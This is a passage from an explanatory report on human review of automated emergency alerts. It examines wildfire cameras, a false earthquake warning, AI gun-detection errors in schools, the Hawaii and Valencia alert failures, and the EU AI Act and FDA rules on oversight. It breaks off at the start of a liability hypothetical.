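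EPRI also reports that the false positive rate fell from about 1.6% in July to 0.37% in October. Pano's 23 stations each produced a panorama every minute, or about 33,000 a day in total. If the rate refers to panoramas, there would have been about 530 false detections a day in July and more than 120 in October. The analysts were clearly doing useful work, but it is unknown how many real fires they rejected along with the dust and geyser steam. The project planned to count missed fires, but the count does not appear in the published results.

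*Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) reports another group's test of its own model in June and July 2022. The model detected 869 smoke events, on average 2 minutes and 57 seconds sooner than a human operator. It eventually found every event on the test's list, which suggests that the list may have left out fires nobody noticed. If a reviewer takes three minutes to open and confirm an alert, the model loses its average time advantage over an operator watching the same camera.

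The cameras' lead over emergency calls can be much larger. A meteorologist at Arizona's largest utility puts it at 45 minutes on average, although a colleague there says it is 10 to 25 minutes in some cases. A three-minute human check uses up little of a lead that long, but it uses up most of the lead near a town where somebody would call within five minutes.

*FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (2021) reports a laboratory test which suggests that reviewers may reject alerts for real fires when the smoke is still small or faint. Three people with experience of wildfire camera images judged whether each image showed smoke. They rarely mistook anything else for smoke, but they missed a good deal of real smoke early in a fire. The expert who had set the correct answers could look at later frames, in which the smoke had grown. A reviewer with a single new image may make the same mistakes, most likely in the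 first minutes, when an alert is most useful. She could mark a doubtful alert for a second look two minutes later instead of rejecting it.

Smoke sensors, a different technology from cameras, missed some fires in a federal test because the wind blew the smoke away from the sensors, according to Kurrant's *U.S. Federal Audit Finds AI Wildfire Sensors Failed to Reliably Detect Fires*.

Fire staff can also use the cameras to correct mistaken reports from people. In Santa Barbara County, somebody reported a boat on fire off the coast. Fire staff checked the cameras and saw a thick bank of sea fog, which the AI had not flagged. Driscoll told Scientific American that before the cameras, a crew had to drive out to check whether a reported fire was real. Avoiding these trips may prove as valuable as the early alerts, and it doesn't depend on the AI being right.

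### Earthquake warnings leave no time for a reviewer

ShakeAlert, the automatic earthquake warning system described earlier, has only seconds to warn people. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so if a reviewer spent 30 seconds on the data, they would cover about 105 kilometres in that time. Everyone within that distance, where the shaking is strongest, would get the warning too late.

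The US Geological Survey's false alert about an earthquake in Nevada went out at 8:06 a.m. on December 4, 2025, and reached phones as far away as San Francisco. Staff had taken down the event report by 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025) reports that the agency announced the cancellation on social media at 8:45, 39 minutes after the warning.

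Besides the three stations with communication faults, USGS found one with a broken seismometer and a city station that had picked up local noise, which is common and normally harmless. A Berkeley scientist who works on the system told Graff that the software should have discarded the bad data and that this was the first false alert since public warnings began in 2019. Technicians temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated.

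People decided to disconnect stations from the warning system once they had time to think. This lowered the risk of another false alert but could have slowed a warning about a real earthquake in Nevada. The permanent repair involves a similar tradeoff. If engineers require two more stations to agree and this takes four seconds, the shaking travels another 14 kilometres before anyone gets a warning. USGS plans to improve the safeguards while keeping the system extremely fast.

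The Geological Survey owes the main explanation for a false alert that nobody reviewed, because it operates the software. Others delivered the alert, including the federal emergency agency's phone alert system, the MyShake app and the makers of phone operating systems. The people who run these services can explain how the alert reached the public, but not why the software falsely detected an earthquake. California's governor linked the error to federal staff cuts. The Interior Department, which includes the Survey, replied that the cause was "purely technical". Even if that is correct, people chose the safeguards and decided how much maintenance the stations would get, and Congress can question them about both.

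The Survey published its account 40 days after the alert. It explained the faults station by station but did not name any official or office responsible for the safeguards. A full answer to lawmakers would also include who approved the rule for discarding bad data, how they had tested it and who will approve the new one. These records matter more for an automatic system than for a reviewed one, because an automatic system has no duty officer whose decision investigators can examine.

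### How much time there is for review

An agency can calculate how long it has to review an alert by subtracting the time the response takes from the time left until the response must be complete. Suppose a flood forecast at 6:00 predicts that a river will reach a town at 18:00, and evacuation takes seven hours. Officials have to warn people by 11:00, which leaves five hours for review. If a storm will flood a campsite in 40 minutes and the campers need 30 minutes to reach high ground, ten minutes remain, including any wait before a reviewer opens the alert.

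If review does not fit, the agency can still act first and correct itself later, provided the action is reversible.

| Decision | Usual time for review | Can the agency take the action back? | Review that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake warning | None | Trains can restart, but phone messages stay sent | Tests beforehand, correction afterwards |
| Smoke on a remote hillside | Minutes | Engines can turn back | A check before they leave or while they drive |
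| River flood warning | Hours | Only in part, once people have left home | Comparison with gauges and other forecasts |
| Crew assignments across several fires | Hours or days | Slowly, because crews have to travel | Commanders compare several plans |
| Damage assessment | Days | Yes | Inspections, including of buildings the AI passed |

A forecaster with five hours to review an AI model's flood prediction can read the gauges upstream, compare the prediction with one from a conventional model, call a dam operator and wait for the next model run. If a flash flood threatens a campsite, she might have time only to look at the radar. A weather service could therefore leave river warnings to its forecasters and let a gauge in a steep valley set off a siren automatically.

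In testimony on AI and wildfires, GAO warned that AI can convey inaccurate information and that there are few past examples of rare events to learn from. Extreme floods are also rare, so one may be unlike any in the model's training data or the forecaster's experience. More time to review the alert does not solve this problem, and the forecaster should then give more weight to measurements than to the model's confidence.

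#### Damage assessment

After a disaster, software can compare aerial images from before and after and mark the buildings that look destroyed. Officials use the results to decide where to send inspectors and aid. If the software misses a destroyed house, the family who lived there may wait weeks for help. But because the buildings stay in place, inspectors can check them and measure the kinds of errors that cannot be measured for camera networks.

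Suppose the software marks 400 of a town's 5,000 buildings as destroyed, and inspectors confirm 360. They also visit a random 200 of the 4,600 unmarked buildings and find 6 destroyed. That rate of 3% implies about 138 missed buildings. The software's positive predictive value is 90% (360 out of 400), but its sensitivity is only about 72% (360 out of 498). If the inspectors had visited only the marked buildings, they would have found the 40 false alarms but none of the missed buildings. A camera network could likewise check a random sample of stored images that produced no alert or that reviewers rejected.

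Some of this work can happen before a disaster. Cal Fire uses AI maps of buildings, evacuation routes and the cleared ground around homes across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). Local staff can add a missing road to such a map months before an evacuation.

#### Where to send the crews

When several fires burn at once, commanders have to divide crews among them. Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response* describes research by a team that includes Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington. Their method predicts how each fire would develop over two weeks under different levels of firefighting, and a mathematical model then recommends how to divide the crews.

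Jason Fallon, who heads fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Axios that officials will keep control of such decisions. He gave the example of residents at the end of a road who have no cars. A model without this information might send the crew elsewhere, and a commander who knows about the residents has a good reason to override it. A commander with an hour to spare can also add the information to the model and ask for a new plan, but a dispatcher with thirty seconds doesn't have time to do that.

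It will be difficult to tell whether such overrides help. If a commander sends crews to the northern fire against the model's recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened had they gone south. Researchers could simulate both plans, but if they use the same model, the results will tend to favour its recommendation. They would need a separate fire simulator and a record of what the commander knew and why she disagreed.

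## Incidents in which review failed

Review failed in a different way in each of the four cases below. Two involved AI weapon detection in American schools. In one, police acted on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled, and in the other, reviewers confirmed a false alert. In Hawaii, one officer sent a false missile warning that nobody else had to check, and in Valencia, officials authorised a flood warning too late. The Hawaii and Valencia cases did not involve AI, but they show how much depends on who has the authority to warn the public.

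### Kenwood High School: police act on a cancelled alert

The public school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, began using software from the Virginia company Omnilert in 2023. The software searches footage from thousands of existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff look at detections that pass a threshold and forward some of them to the school system, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). Trained staff in the school system's Department of School Safety then validate or cancel each alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

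The same update gives the school system's timeline for the evening of October 20, 2025.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
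| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. He told the local news outlet The Banner that officers pointed guns at him, then handcuffed and searched him. They found the empty bag in his pocket. The first reports described one handcuffed student, but a later lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four friends, according to Simpson (2026), in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

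#### Who could cancel and who could call

Two groups of reviewers saw the image before the principal acted. Omnilert's staff wrongly confirmed that it showed a gun, while the school system's reviewers correctly determined within two minutes that it did not. An Omnilert spokesperson said that most people who know the image shows no gun still think it looks like one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

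Those reviewers had the authority to decide whether the alert was real, and they correctly cancelled it. But the cancellation only closed the case in Omnilert's system. It could not stop someone who had already received the alert from reporting a gun by phone. The principal had no formal role in that decision, but her report was enough to start an armed response.

The school system's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, but clarified within days that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. If the spokesperson got the rule wrong at first, the principal may not have known it either.

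The police department also had the information it needed, because one of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the department. The precinct still sent officers more than ten minutes later. By then, an uncertain detection in a camera image had become a report of a person with a weapon, which gave the officers much less reason to suspect a mistake.

#### What the inspector general found

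Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Banner.

Investigators heard that principals and other administrators had attended in-person training before the system went live, but they could not verify this because they received no attendance logs. The school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and provided no individual training.

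Investigators also found a fault in the message format. The principal received the alert as a text message with a link to a video. She opened the video and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who told her that officers had cleared the grounds.

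This makes it hard to put most of the blame on her. She had eleven minutes to read the cancellation on her phone, so she could have avoided the mistake. But someone who believes a student has a gun will look closely at the gun, and the design made the cancellation easiest to miss at that moment.

WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff read them in Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same format, and training school executives and police twice a year. Charles County, also in Maryland, already sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Banner that principals "are not security experts" and that the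 district had had no false positives.

The report found no evidence of racial bias. According to the inspector general, the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather disagreed with the finding. Allen and his friends are Black. Software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it distinguishes objects less accurately against darker skin. To test for this, researchers would have to compare false alert rates between groups of students. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

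#### How often the reviewers were right

The lawsuit cites the inspector general for its claim that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives. But Matthews explains that the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. The other alerts were not all mistakes, since some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

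For every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the school system and fewer than four required the police. If every detection had gone straight to the police, officers would have made thousands of armed visits to schools for every few that were needed. Human review prevented much harm in Baltimore County. The figures leave out real guns that reviewers dismissed or the software never flagged, so they do not measure any harm that review caused.

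Sending the alert straight to police would not have helped Allen. Police took six minutes to arrive after the principal's report, so an alert sent to them at 7:04 might have brought them by about 7:10. The review took two minutes and reached the correct conclusion, but it only delayed the police response.

#### Consequences and the lawsuit

The superintendent initially defended the system, saying the program "did what it was supposed to do", and resisted calls for a comprehensive evaluation, according to GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Police said their officers responded appropriately to the information they had. In its statement, the department pointed to the principal's call after the cancellation, ArcaMax reports. The school system later accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained administrators, and the police department reminded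 school officers of the procedure for evenings.

The four students sued on November 17, 2026. *Omnilert Litigation*, a web page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, lists the defendants as Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. The students allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures and that Omnilert was negligent. No court has ruled on these claims.

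The complaint alleges failures at nearly every step. It alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error, and that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, adds that the principal allegedly never acknowledged the cancellation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) also alleges that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. If they knew this, they had reason to plan for cancellations before October 2025.

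The students want damages and a court order that would bar the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training. Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families had felt.

A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun. If missed guns cost the company far more in court than false alerts do, its staff will have a reason to forward doubtful images and leave schools to reject them.

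### A clarinet that reviewers took for a rifle

At Kenwood, a second group of reviewers caught the vendor's mistake, but at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the vendor's confirmation was enough to bring the police. In December 2025, the school's ZeroEyes software flagged a student who was carrying a clarinet and wearing military-style clothes for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. ZeroEyes analysts, many of them military and police veterans, check each detection before it goes out, and one of them confirmed this alert. The school went into lockdown, and police searched the building for a person with a rifle before finding the student.

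In practice, the analyst had the power to decide. School staff and police could have questioned the alert, but they had little time and strong reasons to act first. The analyst had an image of someone in camouflage holding a long, dark object as one would hold a rifle, and did not know about the dress-up day. A teacher at the school would have known, and might have recognised the student. An analyst outside the school relies on much the same evidence as the software, so in theory has little scope to correct it.

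ZeroEyes did not accept that anyone had made an error. One of its founders told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them. That can be right under the earlier rule for confirming alerts. If missing a real rifle does 1,000 times the harm of a false lockdown, an analyst should confirm any alert with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real, so a doubtful image may be worth confirming even if it probably shows a clarinet.

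However, the argument depends on how much harm a false alert does. A fire crew that finds no fire can turn back, but armed officers who expect a rifle may shoot someone. If the analyst reports that the object might be a rifle and might be something else, the school can lock its doors while officers approach more cautiously. A plain confirmation leaves out the analyst's doubt, which the officers need to know about.

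The police, the school and the company, which gave the public accounts of the incident, had all taken part in it. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, but the school kept the system and the company defended its review.

### Hawaii: one officer and no second check

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with instructions to take shelter and a statement that it was not a drill. There was no missile. An officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had mistaken an exercise for an attack, and no AI or automatic detector had raised an alert.

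The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates emergency alerting in the United States, published its findings in April 2018. During a shift change, a supervisor had started an unannounced drill by phoning the warning officers and pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but it also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer said he heard that phrase but not "exercise". His colleagues in the room understood that it was a drill.

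The officer could warn the whole state by himself. The software prompted him to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he clicked yes. The prompt didn't prevent the mistake because he was sure, and its wording was the same for tests and live alerts. A second officer would probably have stopped the message, since the others had listened to the same call and understood it correctly. The second students in Skitka's pairs, by contrast, had other work to do.

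The agency learned of the mistake within minutes, and the governor knew by 8:09. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped systems from sending it to more phones, but people who had already received it were not told it was false. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm. Staff posted a correction on social media at 8:20 and consulted federal officials about how to send one to phones. The correction to phones went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

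The FCC blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. The state dismissed the officer, and the agency's administrator resigned. State investigators reported that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. If so, his managers had good reason not to let him alert more than a million people on his own. The agency afterwards required two people to authorise an alert and prepared a correction that staff could send quickly.

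A missile from North Korea could reach Hawaii in about 20 minutes. If a second person in the same room takes ten seconds to confirm the warning, the delay uses less than 1% of that time. The delay would be much longer if the second person had to be found by phone.

### Valencia: a warning that came too late

On October 29, 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Spain's weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, soon after 7:30 that morning. The regional government convened its emergency coordination centre at 5 p.m. At 6:43 p.m. the authority that manages the Júcar river basin emailed the centre about an enormous flow in the Poyo ravine, which runs through several towns south of the city of Valencia. The phone alert went out at 8:11 p.m.

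By then, water had already swept through towns such as Paiporta, and many people were dead or trapped. The alert came 88 minutes after the email and more than three hours after the meeting began. An alert an hour earlier could have helped even without a full evacuation, because climbing to an upper floor takes a few minutes. The alert told people to avoid travelling but didn't tell them to go upstairs. Some victims died in ground-floor homes or while trying to move cars from underground garages.

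No AI system was involved. Forecasters and gauges supplied the warnings, and the regional government was responsible for using them to tell the public what to do. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, led the response and had the power to use the phone-alert system. She said in a television interview in November 2024 that she had not known about the system until the evening of the emergency.

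Pradas has since told the court that technical staff decide on such alerts. The regional government said that the river authority had failed to report the rising flow in the ravine during the two and a half hours before the 6:43 email. That failure would partly excuse the delay before 6:43, but it cannot explain the next 88 minutes.

An investigating judge in Catarroja took a stricter view, holding that the alert was late and mistaken in its content and that the regional government had the duty to protect the population. In March 2025 she named Pradas and her former deputy for emergencies, Emilio Argüeso, as formal suspects in an investigation of negligent homicide and injury. Both had already lost their posts. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, had spent much of that afternoon at a restaurant lunch and reached the coordination centre after the alert had gone out. He announced his resignation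 in November 2025 but kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only the region's high court could investigate him. At the end of 2025 the Catarroja case was still under investigation, and no court had found anyone guilty.

### How cancellations get lost

In both Kenwood and Hawaii, officials cancelled the alert within five minutes of its release, but people kept acting on it. The cancellation changed the alert's status in a computer but did not reach everyone who believed it.

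People can easily forward a copy of an alert to someone who is not on the system's list and so will not be sent the cancellation. The Kenwood principal allegedly sent a screenshot, which continues to show the suspected gun after a reviewer cancels the alert. The fifteen people on Omnilert's list received the cancellation, but the officers who drove to the school apparently did not see it.

Longer recipient lists make this worse. If each recipient independently has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation in time, the chance that at least one misses it is about 23% with five recipients and about 54% with fifteen. Most people who miss it will do nothing, but one phone call is enough to start a response.

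The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would have given the Kenwood precinct three chances to discover the mistake. Dispatch is the most useful place for the check because every armed response has to go through it, no matter who calls.

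The group also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule makes sense only when the cancelled image is the caller's sole evidence. Reviewers can wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who sees one through a window should be able to call the police at once. A dispatcher would therefore have to ask whether the caller saw the gun in person.

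### Who took the blame

| Incident | What the reviewer knew | What the organisation had designed | Who was blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Safety staff knew there was no gun, but the principal had missed their cancellation | Fifteen recipients, a cancellation that was easy to overlook and no link to dispatch | Police pointed to the principal; the inspector general also faulted procedures; the students sued the company and officials |
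| Florida | The analyst saw a rifle-like object but did not know about the dress-up day | Outside analysts whose confirmation set off a lockdown | The school's warning was about students' behaviour; the company denied any error |
| Hawaii | The officer believed the attack was real, while colleagues knew it was a drill | One person could warn the state, with no prepared correction | The state dismissed the officer; the administrator resigned |
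| Valencia | Officials had a red warning and, by 6:43 p.m., a report of extreme flow | A regional power to warn that its holder did not fully understand | The judge named two former officials as suspects; the president resigned |

Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame, partly fits these incidents. The police statement on Kenwood focused on the person who passed on the message, and in Hawaii the person who sent it was dismissed. But senior people also lost their jobs in Hawaii and Valencia. The size of the disaster in Valencia, where about 230 people died, may explain some of the difference, since the public was unlikely to accept the punishment of a junior technician.

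The main cause an inquiry names can also depend on the type of inquiry, so four inquiries into the same evening at Kenwood could each name a different one without making a factual mistake. An inspector general for education can recommend better training and shorter recipient lists, and a communications regulator looks for weak safeguards. A criminal judge has to decide whether particular people broke the law. In a civil suit, lawyers have reason to name everyone who might have to pay.

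### Why incidents are weak evidence about review

Published inquiries don't show how often review fails, because nobody opens an inquiry when a reviewer correctly rejects an alert. Baltimore County's staff received thousands of Omnilert alerts in two years, and the one that became famous ended with guns pointed at students. If reviewers handled 9,999 of every 10,000 alerts well and only the other one led to an inquiry, every published inquiry would describe a failure of review. The same inquiries would appear if review failed a hundred times as often but most failures did no visible harm.

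Successes are also hard for outsiders to verify. In the school system's update, a county councilman said that officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. The update does not describe the examples, so readers cannot judge whether the alert, the reviewer or luck was responsible. Charles County's record of no false positives is hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts its staff received and what they counted as false.

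Hindsight distorts how investigators judge the cases that do get attention. They know that the bag held Doritos and that the ravine flooded, so the evidence for the right decision stands out from everything else officials were dealing with at the time. A fairer test would give the same evidence, with the same deadline, to other trained people who do not know the outcome. If most of them also confirm the clarinet alert, replacing the analyst will not help much.

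Incidents are still good evidence of how review can fail, and one case is enough to prove that a cancellation can be correct, prompt and useless. To learn how often this happens, a school system would also need to examine routine alerts. Each month it could draw a random sample of cancelled alerts and check who opened the cancellation, how long that took and whether anyone had already called the police. Aviation safety programs have long collected confidential near-miss reports from pilots for a similar reason, because a mistake caught in time can reveal the same weakness as a crash.

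## What the law requires of reviewers and who pays for harm

Regulation and liability law both deal mostly with institutions. Regulation sets conditions in advance for the software, its vendors and the services that use it. After an alert goes wrong, liability law decides who compensates the victims, and employers usually pay for their staff's mistakes.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, a guide from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the annex's entry on emergencies, which covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch or prioritise the dispatch of police, firefighters or medical aid, and systems that triage emergency patients. Emergency services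 may use high-risk systems if the systems meet extra requirements.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that listens to an emergency call for signs of a life-threatening condition and helps the call-taker judge its severity. The Commission counts this assistant as high-risk even though a person makes the decision. It closely resembles the software in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate the call.

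A vendor therefore can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. However, the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

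#### What the vendor has to build

Article 14 of the Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
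- stop the system safely

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much. In Skitka's second experiment, such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Article 14 also mentions only the danger of relying on a machine too much. It does not mention alert fatigue, although a reviewer whose last ten alerts were all false is more likely to rely on the machine too little.

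The Act requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, so a single dispatcher may reject a cardiac arrest alert.

#### What the organisation has to provide

Article 26 applies to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

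The duty officer in the hypothetical wildfire had competence, training and authority, but she lacked a colleague to take the radio while she opened the alert. A court could treat that as missing "support", but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, and no court has yet had to decide how much understaffing it permits. Organisations also need to keep logs for only six months. If a family first consults a lawyer eight months after a death, the service may already have lawfully deleted the log that records how long the alert stayed on the screen.

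Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work. Writing that description might help a manager notice in time that, for example, the only officer assigned to review alerts also runs the radio.

Neither article imposes a duty on the reviewer personally. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies. But each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined, so a city's fire service may face no fine.

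#### When the duties start

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed its high-risk rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI, in a milder form since July 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as call classification and dispatch |
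| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row affects public and private emergency services differently. If a system was on the market before the rules began, they normally apply only once the vendor significantly changes its design. But vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private ambulance company could in principle keep using an unchanged older system indefinitely without complying.

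The 2028 date will often apply to hospital alerts, because software that diagnoses patients or predicts their condition can count as a medical device. Some dispatch software may fall under both routes, so a careful vendor would prepare for the earlier date.

The duty in the first row is the only one under the Act that directly concerns reviewers' knowledge. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

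Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly bought time. The postponement leaves emergency services about a year to test whether their reviewers can do what Article 14 assumes.

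### Is a smoke-detecting camera high-risk?

A camera receives no emergency calls, so the entry on emergencies can cover it only through the part about dispatch. Under the European Commission's draft, systems that warn of an emergency before anyone calls are high-risk only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services.

Suppose a Portuguese fire service is choosing between two products. The first draws a box around possible smoke, estimates its location and notifies an officer. The second also recommends sending two engines from a particular station. The second is very probably high-risk, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a wildfire system that clearly recommends how to allocate staff, even if it only supports human decisions. The first resembles another example, software that looks for early signs of disaster but has no link to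 dispatch, and the Commission treats that software as outside the rules.

But an officer who receives a smoke alert has little to decide except whether and where to send engines. The vendor of the first product would answer that the vendor's intended purpose is what matters under the Act, and that its product only provides information. Under the Act, instructions and sales material help to establish that purpose, so the vendor's argument is weaker if its brochure advertises "faster dispatch to the right location".

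The draft also prevents a vendor from splitting a product to avoid the rules. If one module detects smoke and another turns the detection into a recommended response, regulators will treat them as a single system. A fire service that connects an ordinary smoke detector to its dispatch software, so that alerts automatically send out fire engines, could take on the vendor's duties because it has changed the product's purpose. The original vendor does not have to help with this change if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

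Annex III also covers "safety components" in the supply of electricity, which under the amended definition include components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A smoke-detection camera might therefore be high-risk when a power company uses its alerts to decide when to shut off lines, but not when a fire service uses the same camera. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either use.

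Preparatory tasks are exempt. The Commission's example is software that interprets weather data before a probable fire so that commanders can position crews. Human analysts and a commander evaluate its output before anyone acts. Their review helps show that the task is preparatory, but it would not exempt a system that recommends a response to a fire already burning.

If the rules do not cover a smoke camera, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to the people who review its alerts, but the fire service can still write the same conditions into its contract and staffing plan.

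### When US clinical software escapes device regulation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A company whose software counts as a device has to follow the rules for devices, which may include getting the agency's permission before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains the four conditions. All of them must hold:

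1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from devices that measure the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

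The fourth condition is a legal test of human review, and a score with no explanation would not meet it. The FDA recommends that a company meet the condition by describing in plain language how it developed and tested the software and which data it used. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, even if it explains its recommendations well, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

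In two of the FDA's examples, whether the agency actively regulates software depends on how urgent the situation is. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from smoking, weight, blood pressure and a blood test can go without active regulation. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. The agency makes the same distinction between advice on chronic back pain and advice on back pain after an accident.

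As a result, most emergency alert systems are devices. The Taiwanese software that reads electrocardiograms would fail the first condition, because an electrocardiogram is a pattern from a device that measures the body. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within hours would probably fail the fourth. CONCERN, which searches nursing records and updates a coloured icon every hour, is harder to classify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". The 2026 revision moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third condition to the fourth but did not change the agency's approach.

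The exclusion covers advice to health care professionals, and 911 dispatchers might not qualify because they may have no clinical licence. Even if they do qualify, the time limit is likely to make software a device if it tells a dispatcher that someone is probably in cardiac arrest. Smoke and gun detectors have no medical purpose, so the FDA's rules do not cover them.

European and American regulators thus agree that giving a person the final say does not make emergency software safe enough to leave unregulated. But neither set of rules requires anyone to show that reviewed alerts lead to better outcomes than the same alerts acted on directly.

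### A true alert, wrongly rejected

No court appears to have held anyone liable for mishandling an AI emergency alert. Older cases about mishandled emergency calls are the best guide.

In a hypothetical case, a woman in a California city calls 911 because her husband has collapsed. AI software raises a cardiac arrest alert. The dispatcher, a city employee, rejects it after eight seconds without asking whether the husband is breathing normally, a question her protocol requires. She sends an ambulance at a lower priority. It arrives after 14 minutes instead of six, and he dies. His family claims $2 million.

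#### The dispatcher

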